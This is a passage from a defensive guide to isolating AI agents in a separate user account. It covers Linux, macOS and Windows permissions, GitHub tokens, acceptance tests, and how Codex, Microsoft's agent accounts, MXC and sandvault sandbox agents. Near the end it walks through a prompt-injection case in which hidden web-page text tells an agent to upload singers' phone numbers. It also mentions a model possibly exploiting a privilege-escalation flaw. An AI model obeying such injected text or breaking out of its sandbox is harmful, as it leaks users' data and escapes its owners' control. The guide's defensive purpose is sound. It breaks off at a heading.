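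The "Administration" and "Workflows" permissions deserve particular care. According to damln's *Fine-grained repository permissions*, "Administration" covers deleting the repository and making it public. "Workflows" lets the holder edit scripts that GitHub runs automatically on its own servers.

Even the narrowest fine-grained token can read every public repository on GitHub, which does little harm. A bigger problem is that fine-grained tokens don't yet work for repositories to which someone else has invited the user as a collaborator. If Maria helps with a friend's site, she would need a classic token, which would also give access to all her own repositories. To avoid this, she could create a separate GitHub login for the agent and have the friend invite that login to the one repository, so that its classic token would give access to little else.

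All this takes some effort, and Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but "high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The effort is still worth it, mainly because everything works when Maria grants too much, so she may not find out until something goes wrong. If she grants too little, a command fails, she sees why, and she can add the missing permission in a few minutes.

### An example: editing a small website

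Maria runs the website of her choir. It has about thirty pages, which she keeps in a private GitHub repository, and a hosting company publishes whatever is in the repository's main branch. She wants the agent to update the concert dates, add a photo gallery and fix the layout on phones. Her computer runs Ubuntu. She goes through what the job seems to require:

- The site's files go into the project folder. One of them contains the password for the mail service behind the contact form. The form doesn't have to work while the agent is editing, so she puts a dummy value in its place. The real password is still in Git's record of older versions, so she also changes it at the mail service.
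- For the gallery, she copies forty concert photos into the project folder. The agent gets no access to her photo library.
- The program that builds the pages is one she installs herself, with administrator rights. The agent can preview the site without such rights. On Linux, a web server normally needs them only if it uses a port (a numbered connection point) below 1024, so if the agent asks for `sudo` to start the preview, she can tell it to use port 8080.
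- To check the layout, the agent uses a browser with an empty profile.
- She considers a GitHub token with permission to change the repository's contents. But GitHub treats anything done with her token as done by her, so the agent could change the main branch and publish a page that she hasn't seen. She therefore creates a token that can only read this one repository and expires after seven days. When the work is ready, she fetches the changes into her own copy, reads them and uploads them from her main account. (Sandvault has a similar arrangement, in which the user fetches the agent's changes back into the original repository.)
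- The passwords for the hosting company and the domain name stay in her main account. The agent can edit every page without them.
- The agent would like visitor statistics to decide which pages matter most. These are behind her Google login, so she downloads them as a spreadsheet and puts that in the project folder.
- If the site needs a stock photo, she buys it.
- She creates a separate key for the model with a limit of $20 a month.
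- Her nightly backup runs from the main account and includes the project folder. She keeps thirty days of versions, on a disk that the agent account can't open.

With this setup, the agent can still ruin all thirty pages in the project folder, but she can restore them in a few minutes from GitHub or the backup. A malicious program in the account could copy the site, most of which is already public, and spend up to $20 on the model. When the job is finished, she deletes the token and the key.

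## How is the account set up and tested?

Maria needs administrator rights to set up the agent account, but not to use it. In these steps, her account is called `maria` and the new one `agent`.

1. Create a standard account and give it a password that she uses nowhere else.
   - Windows: in Settings, she opens Accounts, then Other users, and chooses to add an account. Microsoft's *Manage User Accounts in Windows* gives the way past the request for an email address, which is to choose "I don't have this person's sign-in information" and then "Add a user without a Microsoft account". Microsoft recommends a Microsoft account, partly because it synchronises across devices, but for an agent that is a reason to avoid one.
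   - macOS: in System Settings, she opens Users & Groups, clicks Add User and chooses "Standard". According to Apple's *Add a user or group on Mac*, she can't change the account name later.
   - Ubuntu: she runs `sudo adduser agent`. The new account can't use `sudo` unless somebody adds it to the group of that name.
2. Close the main home folder.
   - macOS: `chmod 700 /Users/maria`
   - Linux: `chmod 700 /home/maria`
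   - Windows: the profile folder is already private. If she has folders directly on `C:\`, she should copy them into Documents and delete the originals. A folder that she moves can keep its old, open permissions.
3. Install the software. Maria installs whatever everyone on the computer may use, such as a browser, from an administrator account. The agent program often has to go into the agent account itself. Anthropic's installer for Claude Code, for instance, puts the program in the home folder of whoever runs it, so the agent account couldn't open a copy in Maria's.
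4. Sign in as `agent` and log in to the model with the agent's own credential. On a Mac, she should do this from the agent account's desktop at least once. *claude daemon*, a macOS guide by the programmer Jonathan Chang, warns that the store of saved passwords may not work otherwise.
5. Share one project folder, or give the agent its own copy of the work.
6. Run the acceptance test below before giving the agent a real task.

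Code of Honor's sandvault automates most of this on macOS.

Sources disagree about step 2. Tenable's macOS command includes the option `-R`, which also changes the permissions of everything inside the home folder. Ubuntu's *User management* advises against this, because restricting the home folder itself is enough to keep other accounts out of its contents, and changing the rest can have unintended effects. Ubuntu's advice is better on a Mac too, because overwriting the Drop Box folder's permissions stops it from accepting files from other accounts, according to the forum thread *What are the correct home folder permissions*.

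If Maria has to keep her home folder at 711 so another program can pass through it, she can look for exposed files with `find ~ -perm -o+r`. This command, from JLarky's *Running a Local Sandboxed macOS Desktop Using VNC and a Restricted User*, lists everything whose own permissions let any account read it. Some of the results will be safe because they are inside closed folders.

In step 4, many people skip the login screen and switch accounts in a terminal. Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) describes a programmer on Debian who has worked this way for months. He opens a new terminal tab, switches to the agent account with `su`, and gives every session there a yellow status bar so that he can't confuse it with his own. The agent has settings files similar to his but without the secrets, and its own database logins, which have no administrator rights. (A database has its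 own list of users, so the operating system's account doesn't limit what the agent can do in it.)

It is safer to switch to the agent's account with `su - agent`, including the hyphen, or `sudo -iu agent` than with plain `su agent`, which passes on most of the environment variables from Maria's terminal. These variables are settings that a program hands to the programs it starts, and people often keep tokens in them.

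### Sharing a folder

The project folder should be outside Maria's home folder, for example at `/srv/project` on Linux, `/Users/Shared/project` on a Mac or `C:\Project` on Windows. Otherwise, on Linux and macOS, she would have to let the agent's account pass through her home folder again.

The usual complaint about shared folders is that one account can't edit what the other has created. On Linux it happens like this:

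1. The agent creates `dates.html`. Most programs request permissions of 666 for a new file, which would let everyone read and write it.
2. Every process has a umask, a number that specifies which permissions to remove from new files. It is often 022, which removes write permission for the group and for others.
3. The file therefore ends up as 644. It belongs to `agent`, so Maria can read it but not save changes to it.

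Setting the agent's umask to 002 is an unreliable fix for this. The file should then have mode 664, which would let the shared group write to it, but *claude daemon* found that the file-writing tool in Claude Code 2.0.69 ignored the umask. That version dates from 2025 and later ones may behave differently, but the agent will also run many other programs, and any of them could have the same fault.

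Inherited permissions are more dependable, since they belong to the folder and not to the program. Ubuntu's *umask* manual page explains that Linux ignores the umask if the parent folder has a default access control list, and gives the new file the permissions in that list. If Maria has set up `/srv/project` with the group `project` and permissions of 2770, as in the earlier example, she needs one more command:

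`sudo setfacl -d -m g::rwx /srv/project`

The group will then normally be able to write to new files in the folder and in any new subfolders. Existing files need `sudo chmod -R g+rwX /srv/project` run once. Linux still removes any permission that the program creating a file didn't request, so if a program explicitly requests mode 644, Maria can't edit the file it creates.

macOS doesn't have this weakness, because its inherited entries apply separately from the three-digit permissions. Maria creates the folder, closes it to everyone else with `chmod 700`, and adds an entry for the agent:

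`chmod -R +a "agent allow read,write,execute,append,delete,delete_child,readattr,writeattr,readextattr,writeextattr,readsecurity,file_inherit,directory_inherit" /Users/Shared/project`

She then repeats the command with `maria` in place of `agent` so she can edit what the agent creates. The last two items in the list make new files and folders inherit the entry. She can also set permissions in the Finder's Get Info window, but its "Apply to enclosed items" option only changes items already in the folder.

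On Windows, new files inherit their folder's permissions anyway. The problem with a folder on `C:\` is that it inherits too much, so Maria replaces the inherited entries with her own:

`icacls C:\Project /inheritance:r /grant maria:(OI)(CI)F agent:(OI)(CI)M SYSTEM:(OI)(CI)F`

`F` means full control, `M` means permission to modify, and `(OI)(CI)` passes the entry on to files and subfolders. She should run this in Command Prompt, because PowerShell treats the brackets differently.

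On all three systems, a file moved into the folder from elsewhere on the same disk may keep its old permissions, whereas a copied file gets the folder's.

According to Git's documentation, Git refuses by default to read the settings of a repository that belongs to another account. The agent can get past this by listing the folder as safe in its own Git settings, which does Maria no harm. But Git checks only who owns the repository. If Maria owns it and the agent can write to it, Git will run for her without a warning, using settings that the agent may have changed. Some of those settings can start other programs under her account.

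### Keeping two copies

With a separate copy, neither account can write to the other's files. Maria could do the choir website this way:

1. In the agent account, she uses the read-only GitHub token to copy the repository to `/home/agent/site`.
2. The agent edits that copy and commits its changes, which means recording them in Git.
3. In her own copy, Maria fetches the changes with `git fetch --upload-pack='sudo -u agent git-upload-pack' /home/agent/site main`.
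4. She reads them with `git diff HEAD...FETCH_HEAD`. Her own files haven't changed yet.
5. If she is satisfied, she runs `git merge FETCH_HEAD` and uploads the result to GitHub.

The long option in step 3 runs `git-upload-pack`, the program that reads the repository, under the agent account. This is necessary because Maria can't open the agent's home folder, and it is also safer. Git's manual warns against running most Git commands inside an untrusted repository, but `git-upload-pack` is designed to avoid dangerous settings, and the manual describes copying an untrusted repository this way as safe. For extra safety, the manual suggests running the program under another account, so that a mistake in it would expose only that account.

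The programmer at Illuminated Computing also keeps two copies, but he set up the link in the agent's copy, pointing to his own account. To use it, he has to log in to the main account from inside the agent account, where a malicious program could record the password or key. Running the fetch from the main account avoids this risk.

Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes* describes the same choice between a shared folder and separate copies for agents in Docker sandboxes. It recommends the shared folder when a person and an agent work together one exchange at a time. If the person switches to another branch, the agent's files in that folder change too. With separate copies, the agent's changes stay in the sandbox until someone fetches them or the agent uploads them.

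The separate copy is the better default for anything already in Git. It takes one command per exchange, avoids the permission problems above, and makes it hard to accept a change without a chance to read it first. Maria still has to be careful about running anything the agent wrote, however it reached her.

Shared folders suit documents, photos and spreadsheets, which most people don't keep in Git. She can get some of the same protection by keeping the originals in a folder that the agent can only read and having it save its results in another.

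### Giving a desktop agent its own session

An agent that takes screenshots and moves the mouse should run in a session started by logging in as `agent`. Switching accounts in a terminal isn't enough. In *Claude Daemon 2*, Chang (2025) describes starting Claude Code on a Mac with `sudo`, which changed the user ID but left the process in his own login session. The agent couldn't open a browser, and its screenshots showed his screen.

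Chang logged in to the agent account's desktop, left a small server running there, and sent it commands from his main account. This worked, but he let every account on the Mac write to the server's connection and the file with the commands, so any of them could have sent commands to the agent account.

JLarky's method is simpler:

1. Maria turns on Screen Sharing in the Mac's sharing settings and allows only `agent` to use it.
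2. She turns on fast user switching, which lets two people stay logged in at once, and logs in as `agent`.
3. She switches back to her own desktop. The agent's session keeps running.
4. She opens the Screen Sharing app and connects to the agent's desktop, which appears in a window on hers.

macOS normally refuses to let a computer control its own screen. JLarky gets around this by using SSH to forward another port (5901) to the one that Screen Sharing uses (5900), which requires the Mac's Remote Login setting to be on. Both settings let other computers on the network try to connect, so she should turn them off when she doesn't need them. She should also turn off the shared clipboard in the Screen Sharing app. Otherwise a password she copies on her own desktop may be readable on the agent's.

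Windows can also keep two people logged in, but its ordinary editions display only one desktop at a time. Programs on the hidden desktop keep running, but screenshots and mouse clicks often fail there, so a desktop agent may work only while Maria has switched to its session or if it runs on a second computer. Linux desktops have a similar limitation. A common workaround is a virtual display such as Xvfb, which draws the agent's windows in memory instead of on the screen.

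### The acceptance test

Maria first creates a file, `marker.txt`, containing a harmless sentence at the top level of her home folder. On Linux and macOS she sets its permissions to 644, which lets other accounts read it, so that only the closed folder protects it. She then checks that the first command below prints the sentence in her own account, because a mistyped path in a closed folder also gives "Permission denied", which would look like a pass.

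She then plugs in her backup disk, signs in as `agent` and types the commands herself. On a Mac, `/Users/maria` replaces `/home/maria`. The Windows commands are for Command Prompt.

| Check | Linux and macOS | Windows | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the marker file | `cat /home/maria/marker.txt` | `type C:\Users\maria\marker.txt` | Access denied |
| Write outside the project folder | `touch /home/maria/x /usr/local/bin/x` | `echo x > C:\Users\maria\x.txt`, then the same in `C:\Windows` | Access denied both times |
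| Request administrator rights | `sudo -l` | Right-click Terminal and choose "Run as administrator" | Linux and macOS refuse, even with the agent account's password. Windows asks for an administrator's password |
| List groups | `id` | `whoami /groups` | No `sudo`, `admin`, `docker`, `lxd`, Administrators or Backup Operators |
| Look for stored credentials | `env`, then `ls -a ~ ~/.ssh` | `set`, then `cmdkey /list` | Only the model login and tokens that Maria gave it |
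| See attached drives | `ls /media/maria` or `ls /Volumes/*` | Open each drive under "This PC" | The backup disk is missing or refuses access |

By default, the agent account can write to its own home folder and to shared places such as `/tmp`, and on Windows it can normally create new folders on `C:\`. This doesn't mean that the setup has failed. On a Mac, `id` also lists `staff` and several groups with long technical names, which is normal. On Windows, the Administrators group may appear with the remark "Group used for deny only". Despite the wording, this is a failure, because the account is an administrator whose full rights haven't been activated yet.

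If the marker file opens, the home folder is probably still open, and `ls -ld /home/maria` will show its permissions.

Maria should also check that permitted actions work. She asks the agent to create a file in the project folder, edits the file from her main account, and has the agent edit it again. The agent should use its own file-writing tool for this, since that tool ignored the umask. She can also ask it to run `id`. If the output differs from what she saw, the agent is running under another account or with old group memberships.

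The test takes a few minutes and is worth repeating after a major system upgrade or any change to the account's groups or folders. It detects wrong settings but not flaws in the kernel. JLarky warns that a separate Mac account helps against accidents but isn't meant to contain malicious software.

### Limits on disk, memory and processing time

A separate account can still use all the computer's free disk space, memory and processing time. If the agent leaves a program running that writes the same error to a log file thousands of times a second, the disk may be full by morning, and then Maria's own programs can't save anything.

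Linux has the best controls. A disk quota caps the space that files belonging to `agent` may take up, including those in the project folder, once an administrator has turned quotas on for the disk. Most current versions can also limit an account's memory and processing time:

`sudo systemctl set-property user-1001.slice MemoryMax=6G CPUQuota=200%`

This limits the account to 6 gigabytes of memory and the equivalent of two processor cores, which would suit a computer with 16 gigabytes and eight cores. The number 1001 stands for the agent's user ID, which `id -u agent` prints. The limits cover programs in the agent's own login session. If Maria starts the agent from her terminal with `su` or `sudo`, Linux generally counts it as part of her session and the limits don't apply. She can avoid this by signing in as the agent at the login screen or through SSH.

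On a Mac, she can use Disk Utility to create a separate volume with a maximum size and put the project folder on it. The agent can still fill the main disk, because its home folder remains there. On Windows, she can set a disk quota for each account in the drive's properties. Neither system has a simple setting that caps one account's total memory or processing time. Someone who needs a firm cap on these is better off with a virtual machine, which gets a fixed share of both.

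### Updates and start-up items

The separation between accounts depends on the kernel having no known flaws, so system updates matter more once an agent is using the computer. The programmer at Illuminated Computing now installs updates by hand more often, although his system also installs them automatically. He worries that a more capable model might look up a privilege escalation flaw and use it. He reports no case of this, but the updates also protect against ordinary malware. Maria has to update programs in the agent's home folder separately, from the agent account.

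About once a month, and after anything suspicious, she should check what starts automatically in the agent account. A malicious program can use these places to survive a restart:

- Linux: `sudo crontab -u agent -l` lists scheduled commands. The folders `.config/autostart` and `.config/systemd/user` in the agent's home folder contain others, and the file `.bashrc` runs whenever a terminal opens.
- macOS: the agent's `Library/LaunchAgents` folder and its login items in System Settings.
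- Windows: Task Scheduler, and the list of start-up apps in the agent account's Settings.

It is best to look at the files from an administrator account, because a malicious program in the agent account could change what the commands there display. Reading the files is safe, but she shouldn't run them.

### Removing and rebuilding the account

Deleting an account doesn't cancel the tokens it held, and a thief may already have copies. Maria should therefore keep a list, in her main account, of every credential she gives the agent and where she can revoke it. When a job ends, she revokes everything on the list: the model key, the GitHub token, any SSH key she has added to a server, and any website session in the agent's browser.

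On Linux, locking the account's password with `sudo passwd -l agent` may not be enough to suspend the account. According to Ubuntu's documentation, someone with an SSH key that the account accepts can still log in, and existing connections stay open. It recommends removing or renaming the account's `.ssh` folder and ending those connections. For a job with a known end date, `sudo chage -E 2026-12-31 agent` sets the account to expire on December 31, 2026.

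To remove the account completely, she first fetches any work she wants to keep and signs the agent out. On Windows, she chooses Remove next to "Account and data" on the settings page where she created the account. On a Mac, she deletes the user in Users & Groups and chooses to delete the home folder too. On Ubuntu, she should use `sudo deluser --remove-home agent`, because `sudo deluser agent` leaves the home folder in place. Linux can reuse user IDs, so a rebuilt agent account could easily end up owning that folder and whatever a malicious program left in it. None of these steps deletes the shared project folder.

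Rebuilding the account is more reliable than searching for everything a suspicious program might have changed, and it is quick if she has written down the commands she used. She should reinstall the software and not copy over the old home folder, because the agent's settings and stored memory could bring the problem back. If she suspects a program obtained administrator rights, she will need to reinstall the operating system, because deleting the account won't be enough.

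## How do software makers use separate accounts for agents?

Some products now create the agent account for the user, who can skip the steps above. OpenAI does this for Codex on Windows, Microsoft for agents that operate the Windows desktop, and the open-source tool sandvault for coding agents on a Mac. The accounts differ a good deal in what they can read, and one can read most of Maria's private files.

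### Codex before it had its own accounts

OpenAI wanted Codex's commands to be able to read almost any file the user can, but with the limits on writing and internet access described earlier. Besides AppContainer, Wiesen considered two other Windows features. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with much stronger isolation, but Codex would have had to work there instead of in the user's own folder with the user's own tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity levels label files and processes as more or less trusted, and a process with a low label can't change anything with a higher one. Codex would have had to give the project folder a low label, which would have let every process with a low label on the computer write to it.

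The first working version ran commands as the real user, with a restricted token. Its setup invented an extra identifier called `sandbox-write`, which belonged to no account, and gave it write access to the working folder. Windows then applied two checks to every write:

1. The account that the command runs under must have permission to write there.
2. At least one identifier on a short list in the token must have permission too. The list contains `sandbox-write`, the current login session, and Everyone, a built-in Windows group.

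Maria has permission to delete her thesis, but nothing on the list does, so a command that tries to delete it fails. Both checks succeed in the working folder, except in the subfolders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, where the setup explicitly denied `sandbox-write`. Denying access to `.git` also stops a command from adding Git settings that would later start programs under Maria's account.

The network block was much weaker. Adding a rule to Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights, and OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for them. Codex instead changed the environment in which commands ran:

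- `HTTPS_PROXY=http://127.0.0.1:9` told programs to send web traffic through a proxy, or go-between server, at an address on the same computer where nothing answers. A similar variable covered Git.
- `GIT_SSH_COMMAND=cmd /c exit 1` made Git's SSH connections fail at once.
- A folder with dummy versions of `ssh` and `scp`, two programs for connecting to other computers, came first in the search path, so Windows found them before the real ones.

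Wiesen calls this block "advisory" because programs can ignore such settings. Git obeys them, so `git push` failed, but a Python script that opened its own connection would have got through. Malware could bypass the block on purpose, but Wiesen also worried about harmless programs that happen to contain their own network code.

### Two accounts and a firewall rule

Windows Firewall could enforce a real block, but OpenAI needed a rule that applied to the agent's commands and nothing else. None of the available rules did that while the commands ran as Maria:

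- A rule for her account would also have cut off her browser.
- A rule for `codex.exe` would have missed Git, Python and everything else that Codex starts, while a rule for `python.exe` would have blocked Maria's own Python programs.
- A rule for port 443, which most websites use, would have blocked far more than the agent.
- A rule for `sandbox-write` was impossible, because the firewall can't match that kind of identifier.

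A firewall rule for an account works if the agent's commands have their own account, so Codex now creates two local accounts, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline. The rule blocks all outbound connections from the offline account and doesn't apply to the online one. Creating the accounts and the rule requires administrator rights, so a separate setup program asks for approval. Codex itself continues to run without those rights.

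The setup program also encrypts both accounts' passwords and stores them where neither account can read them. Otherwise a command running in the offline account might be able to log in to the online one and get around the firewall.

When Codex runs a command such as `npm test`, which tests a software project, this happens:

1. `codex.exe`, under Maria's account, logs in to the sandbox account and starts a small program there called the command runner.
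2. The runner checks the request against the current policy, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026).
3. The runner creates a restricted token with the same short list of identifiers as in the first version.
4. It starts the command with that token, which also applies to any programs the command starts.

OpenAI added the runner because Windows would not reliably let `codex.exe` start a restricted process in another account directly.

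Every write still has to pass both checks, but the first now uses the sandbox account's permissions instead of Maria's. The second check makes the Codex accounts safer in one respect than an ordinary agent account, which could empty a folder like `C:\Thesis` that is open to Authenticated Users. A Codex command would pass the first check there but fail the second, because Authenticated Users isn't on the list. The Everyone group is on the list, so a Codex command can still write to a folder where Everyone has write access.

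### The Codex accounts can read private files

Windows would normally keep the two sandbox accounts out of Maria's profile folder. OpenAI deliberately lets them in. Codex's sandbox is supposed to be able to read whatever the user can, and Wiesen found that without extra permissions even simple file reads would often fail. The setup therefore grants the accounts read access to `C:\Users\<real-user>`, along with the Windows, Program Files and ProgramData folders. He describes the list of folders as best-effort, so some files may remain unreadable, but Maria shouldn't count on that for any particular file. **A separate account does not by itself mean that private files are hidden.**

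Encryption still protects some of the data. On Windows, Chrome and Edge encrypt saved passwords and cookies with keys tied to the user's account, so a sandbox account that copied those files shouldn't be able to decrypt them. Maria's thesis, letters and tax returns usually have no such protection.

A command in the offline account can't send the thesis anywhere itself, but it can print the text, and the harness then sends that output to OpenAI's model as part of the next prompt. The online account is riskier because a malicious program there can read the same files and upload them anywhere.

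To use Codex without exposing her documents, Maria can run it from the agent account she set up herself. The "real user" is then `agent`, so the setup should grant access to the agent's profile folder instead of hers. If she has used Codex in her main account before, the old permissions may still be in place. She can check by asking Codex to print `C:\Users\maria\marker.txt`, the file from the acceptance test.

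The first version, which OpenAI calls `unelevated`, is still in use, but OpenAI recommends it only where the stronger version doesn't work, for instance when an employer's rules block the administrator approval. On a work laptop, Codex may therefore have only the advisory network block. Maria can check by typing `net user`, which lists the local accounts. If the two Codex accounts are missing, the stronger version isn't set up.

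By default, both versions also run commands on a private desktop, which keeps any windows those commands open separate from Maria's. This reduces the problem with programs that run under another account but share the user's screen.

### Microsoft's agent accounts

Microsoft's Copilot Actions, announced in October 2025, is a different kind of agent that operates ordinary Windows programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes how a separate standard account and an agent workspace contain it. In the preview, the workspace is the parallel session mentioned earlier. Microsoft promises to apply its usual criteria for security updates to the security boundaries beneath the workspace.

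The feature is off by default. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can turn it on, and it is then on for everyone who uses the computer.

An agent can get read and write access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on was enough to give access to all six, and the only way to withdraw it was to turn the feature off again. That fitted poorly with Microsoft's stated principle that an agent gets only what the user explicitly provides. From preview build 26100.7344, which Microsoft documented in December 2025, Windows asks for consent by default. Each agent also has a settings page with three choices:

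- "Allow Always" lets the agent use the folders whenever it needs them.
- "Ask every time" makes Windows ask Maria at each request.
- "Never allow" refuses every request.

The choice applies to all six folders together. If Maria allows access so that the agent can sort her holiday photos, it can also read and change the thesis in Documents. A Codex account could read the thesis but not change it. Microsoft's agent has only limited access to the rest of the profile, where browser data and SSH keys are usually stored, so Maria could limit its access to the thesis by moving it to a new folder outside the six, such as `C:\Users\Maria\Private`.

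The six folders aren't always inside the profile. Windows lets people move them elsewhere, and on many computers Documents and Pictures are in OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage. If Maria's are there, a deletion also affects her other devices.

Consent doesn't affect access to folders that are open to all authenticated users, such as `C:\Thesis`. Maria can keep the agent away from her mail program, for example, by installing the program only for herself. Microsoft's controls for the preview don't include a network block, and an agent that books tickets and sends email could hardly work with one.

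From the same preview build, Windows also runs agent connectors in the workspace by default. These are small programs that link an agent to an app or system tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Microsoft requires connectors that run this way to be packaged Windows programs that list their tools, so a script downloaded from a website wouldn't qualify. They can't directly access the user's files unless the user allows it.

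The agent's session is a real second login, which causes some known problems in the preview. Windows doesn't go to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, and shutting down can produce a warning that someone else is still using the computer.

### Execution Containers

On June 2, 2026, Microsoft released details of a more general kit for agent developers, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). The developer writes a policy specifying which files and network destinations an agent may use, and MXC enforces it with one of several kinds of isolation. Only session isolation gives the agent its own account. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), process isolation keeps the agent's code in the user's environment and restricts it there.

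Microsoft published most of the code, and Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, worked through it. A program that uses session isolation does the following:

1. It asks Windows to create a new agent account.
2. It shares the folders that the job needs with that account.
3. It starts a session and runs the agent's commands there.
4. It ends the session and removes the account.

The new account starts without access to any of Maria's folders, including the six from the earlier preview. Because the account is temporary, malware also has less opportunity to persist in it until the next job.

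In the sharing step, Windows passes a permission on to everything inside the shared folder, so a request to share `C:\` would open most of the disk. Microsoft's developers added a filter that drops requests to share whole drives, the Windows folder, `C:\Users` and a few others. A code comment describes the filter as an "emergency mitigation" and notes that it misses some alternative spellings, such as `PROGRA~1` for Program Files. Maria's profile folder isn't among the blocked paths that Holmwood lists, so a careless developer could apparently still share all of it.

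Holmwood couldn't tell from the code what else the account may do, because an unpublished part of Windows controls that. He also found that MXC set only the command's input and output, working folder, time limit and environment variables, so a policy's network rules apparently had no effect on session isolation in that version.

Session isolation has also been slower than process isolation to reach ordinary computers. It required at least a preview build of Windows, according to a June copy of Microsoft's project description in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, while process isolation already ran on Windows 11 24H2. The first release of session isolation had no interactive desktop, so an agent like Copilot Actions couldn't have used it. In August, Microsoft still classed session isolation as experimental.

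Microsoft declared MXC generally available on October 7, 2026, in *Microsoft Execution Containers*. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, a French news report on the release, describes session containers with their own account, desktop and clipboard, and calls only the micro-VMs (lightweight virtual machines) experimental. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* also presents session containers as part of Windows 11. Session containers may therefore now work on ordinary computers, but a developer should check the required Windows build before relying on them.

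During the MXC preview, Microsoft warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It removed the warning the day before the stable release, according to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of public notes on the project. The notes recommend treating MXC as a guardrail for now, which seems sensible because, by their account, no type of isolation changed when the warning was removed.

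MXC may also make separate accounts less necessary for coding agents. OpenAI created its two accounts because Windows Firewall couldn't match `sandbox-write`. MXC's process containers on Windows build on AppContainer, and Holmwood explains that each container has an identifier the firewall can match, so a developer can block its network access without creating an account for it.

Wiesen's objection to AppContainer was that a coding agent's needs aren't known in advance. MXC partly addresses this with a mode that records every refused request, so the developer can see what to add to the policy. Clubic notes that these records are available only for process containers on Windows.

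OpenAI seems to be moving Codex towards MXC. Navigara, a site that analyses code changes, lists a change that lets Codex users choose MXC and describes the two older versions of the sandbox as "legacy". Microsoft also names Codex among the agents that support MXC. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft's management tools for employers will also apply to process containers. A desktop agent would still need a session container, because it needs its own screen and clipboard.

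### sandvault on macOS

Sandvault starts a coding agent in a limited Mac account with one command, such as `sv claude` for Claude Code. Its author at Code of Honor wanted to run agents without approval prompts. He considered containers and virtual machines but wanted something with less overhead. The code has been public since September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

The tool also uses Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, which it starts with the `sandbox-exec` command. Seatbelt takes a list of rules about what a process may do and applies them to that process and any process it starts. These rules apply in addition to file permissions, so they can block access to a file that the permissions allow.

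This is useful on a Mac, where other accounts can usually access exFAT portable disks and some new folders in Maria's home folder. Code of Honor says agents in sandvault can't access the user's home folder, browser profile, credentials or mounted drives. For exFAT disks, the claim probably depends on the Seatbelt rules. Maria can test it by running the acceptance test's commands through sandvault with her backup disk plugged in.

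The agent can work on files the user shares and on its own copies of Git repositories. Code of Honor doesn't list a network block among the features, so the user should assume that a malicious program could upload anything the agent can read.

The extra layer stops Apple's own tools for building apps from working when sandvault runs them in the usual way. The tools use Seatbelt internally, and macOS doesn't allow one Seatbelt sandbox inside another. Code of Honor's *Sandboxing all the way down* reports a later workaround.

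Programs with windows are another difficulty, because macOS ties windows to the logged-in user. Sandvault therefore runs the browser and the iPhone simulator outside the sandbox, and the agent controls them over a network connection. Sandvault uses a small browser called Lightpanda by default, but the user can choose Chrome.

A program that controls Chrome this way can normally make it open files on the disk as well as web pages, and Chrome opens them with the rights of the account it runs under. If Chrome runs under the main account, the agent could read Maria's files through it unless sandvault or Chrome's settings prevent this. She can test this separately by asking the agent to open `file:///Users/maria/marker.txt` in Chrome.

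Code of Honor claims that sandvault "eliminates" the risk from agents that can read files and use credentials, and that agents can run without approvals "without actually being dangerous". These claims are too strong, because a flaw in macOS or a mistake in the Seatbelt rules could still let malware out, and the agent can damage whatever the user shares with it. McQuaid (2026), a programmer, called sandvault his favourite sandbox so far, mainly because it doesn't need Docker, but he was praising its convenience and hadn't published a security test. Code of Honor also makes clodpod, a related tool for people who want a virtual machine.

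### Why each maker added other controls

The table leaves out the system files and programs that every account can normally use, and each account's own home folder.

| Account | Can read | Can write | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodexSandboxOffline | Nearly everything the user can | The working folder, and folders open to Everyone | Firewall blocks outbound connections |
| CodexSandboxOnline | The same | The same | Open |
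| Windows agent account, 2025 preview | Six personal folders with consent, and folders open to all authenticated users | The same six, and wherever all authenticated users can write | No block described |
| MXC session container | Folders that the developer shares, and probably those open to all authenticated users | Shared folders, if the policy allows it | Apparently no block in June 2026 |
| sandvault | Files that the user shares, according to its author | The same | No block described |

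OpenAI wanted an agent that could read widely but write in very few places, so it kept the additional check on writing. It used the separate account mainly so that the firewall could block the agent's network traffic.

Microsoft added a separate session because a desktop agent in the user's own session could act through programs the user already had open. It added a consent step because such an agent is of little use without access to some personal files. File permissions can't distinguish an email Maria wants to send from one she doesn't, so Copilot Actions may ask for approval before a sensitive step. The user can also watch it work and take over. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to have a trusted digital signature so that it can block any that turn out to be malicious.

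Code of Honor describes combining a separate account with Seatbelt as "defense in depth", meaning that one layer should still hold if the other fails. But the layers overlap only partly. If the Seatbelt rules failed, file permissions would still protect Maria's Documents folder, but probably not an exFAT backup disk.

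## Can the account stop data leaving or online actions?

A standard account normally has the same internet access as any other account. File permissions limit which files the agent can read, but it can send anything it can read to any website.

A separate account makes it possible to block the agent's internet access without blocking Maria's. But the account can't limit what the agent does in an online service if the agent has a valid credential for that service.

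### From a web page to a leaked file

Suppose Maria's choir is giving a concert with a guest orchestra, and she asks the agent to copy the programme from the orchestra's website. An attacker has broken into that site and added instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI agent reading the page to look for contact details and upload them to a certain address. The project folder contains a spreadsheet of the singers' phone numbers, which Maria put there for a members' page.

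1. The agent downloads the page. The account has internet access, so nothing prevents this.
2. The harness adds the page's text to the prompt, including the hidden paragraph. The account has no effect here either.
3. The model ignores the paragraph or follows it, depending on how well it resists injections and on any safeguards around it. Suppose it follows it.
4. The model requests a search of Maria's home folder. **The account helps here:** the operating system refuses, because the command runs under the agent account.
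5. The model requests a search of the project folder and finds the spreadsheet. The agent account has access to it, so the command succeeds.
6. The model requests a command that uploads the spreadsheet. This succeeds too, unless a firewall rule blocks it.

The account has limited the loss to one spreadsheet instead of all of Maria's documents. She can reduce it further by leaving the phone numbers out of the project folder, using a model that better resists prompt injections, or blocking the upload.

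### How often injections succeed

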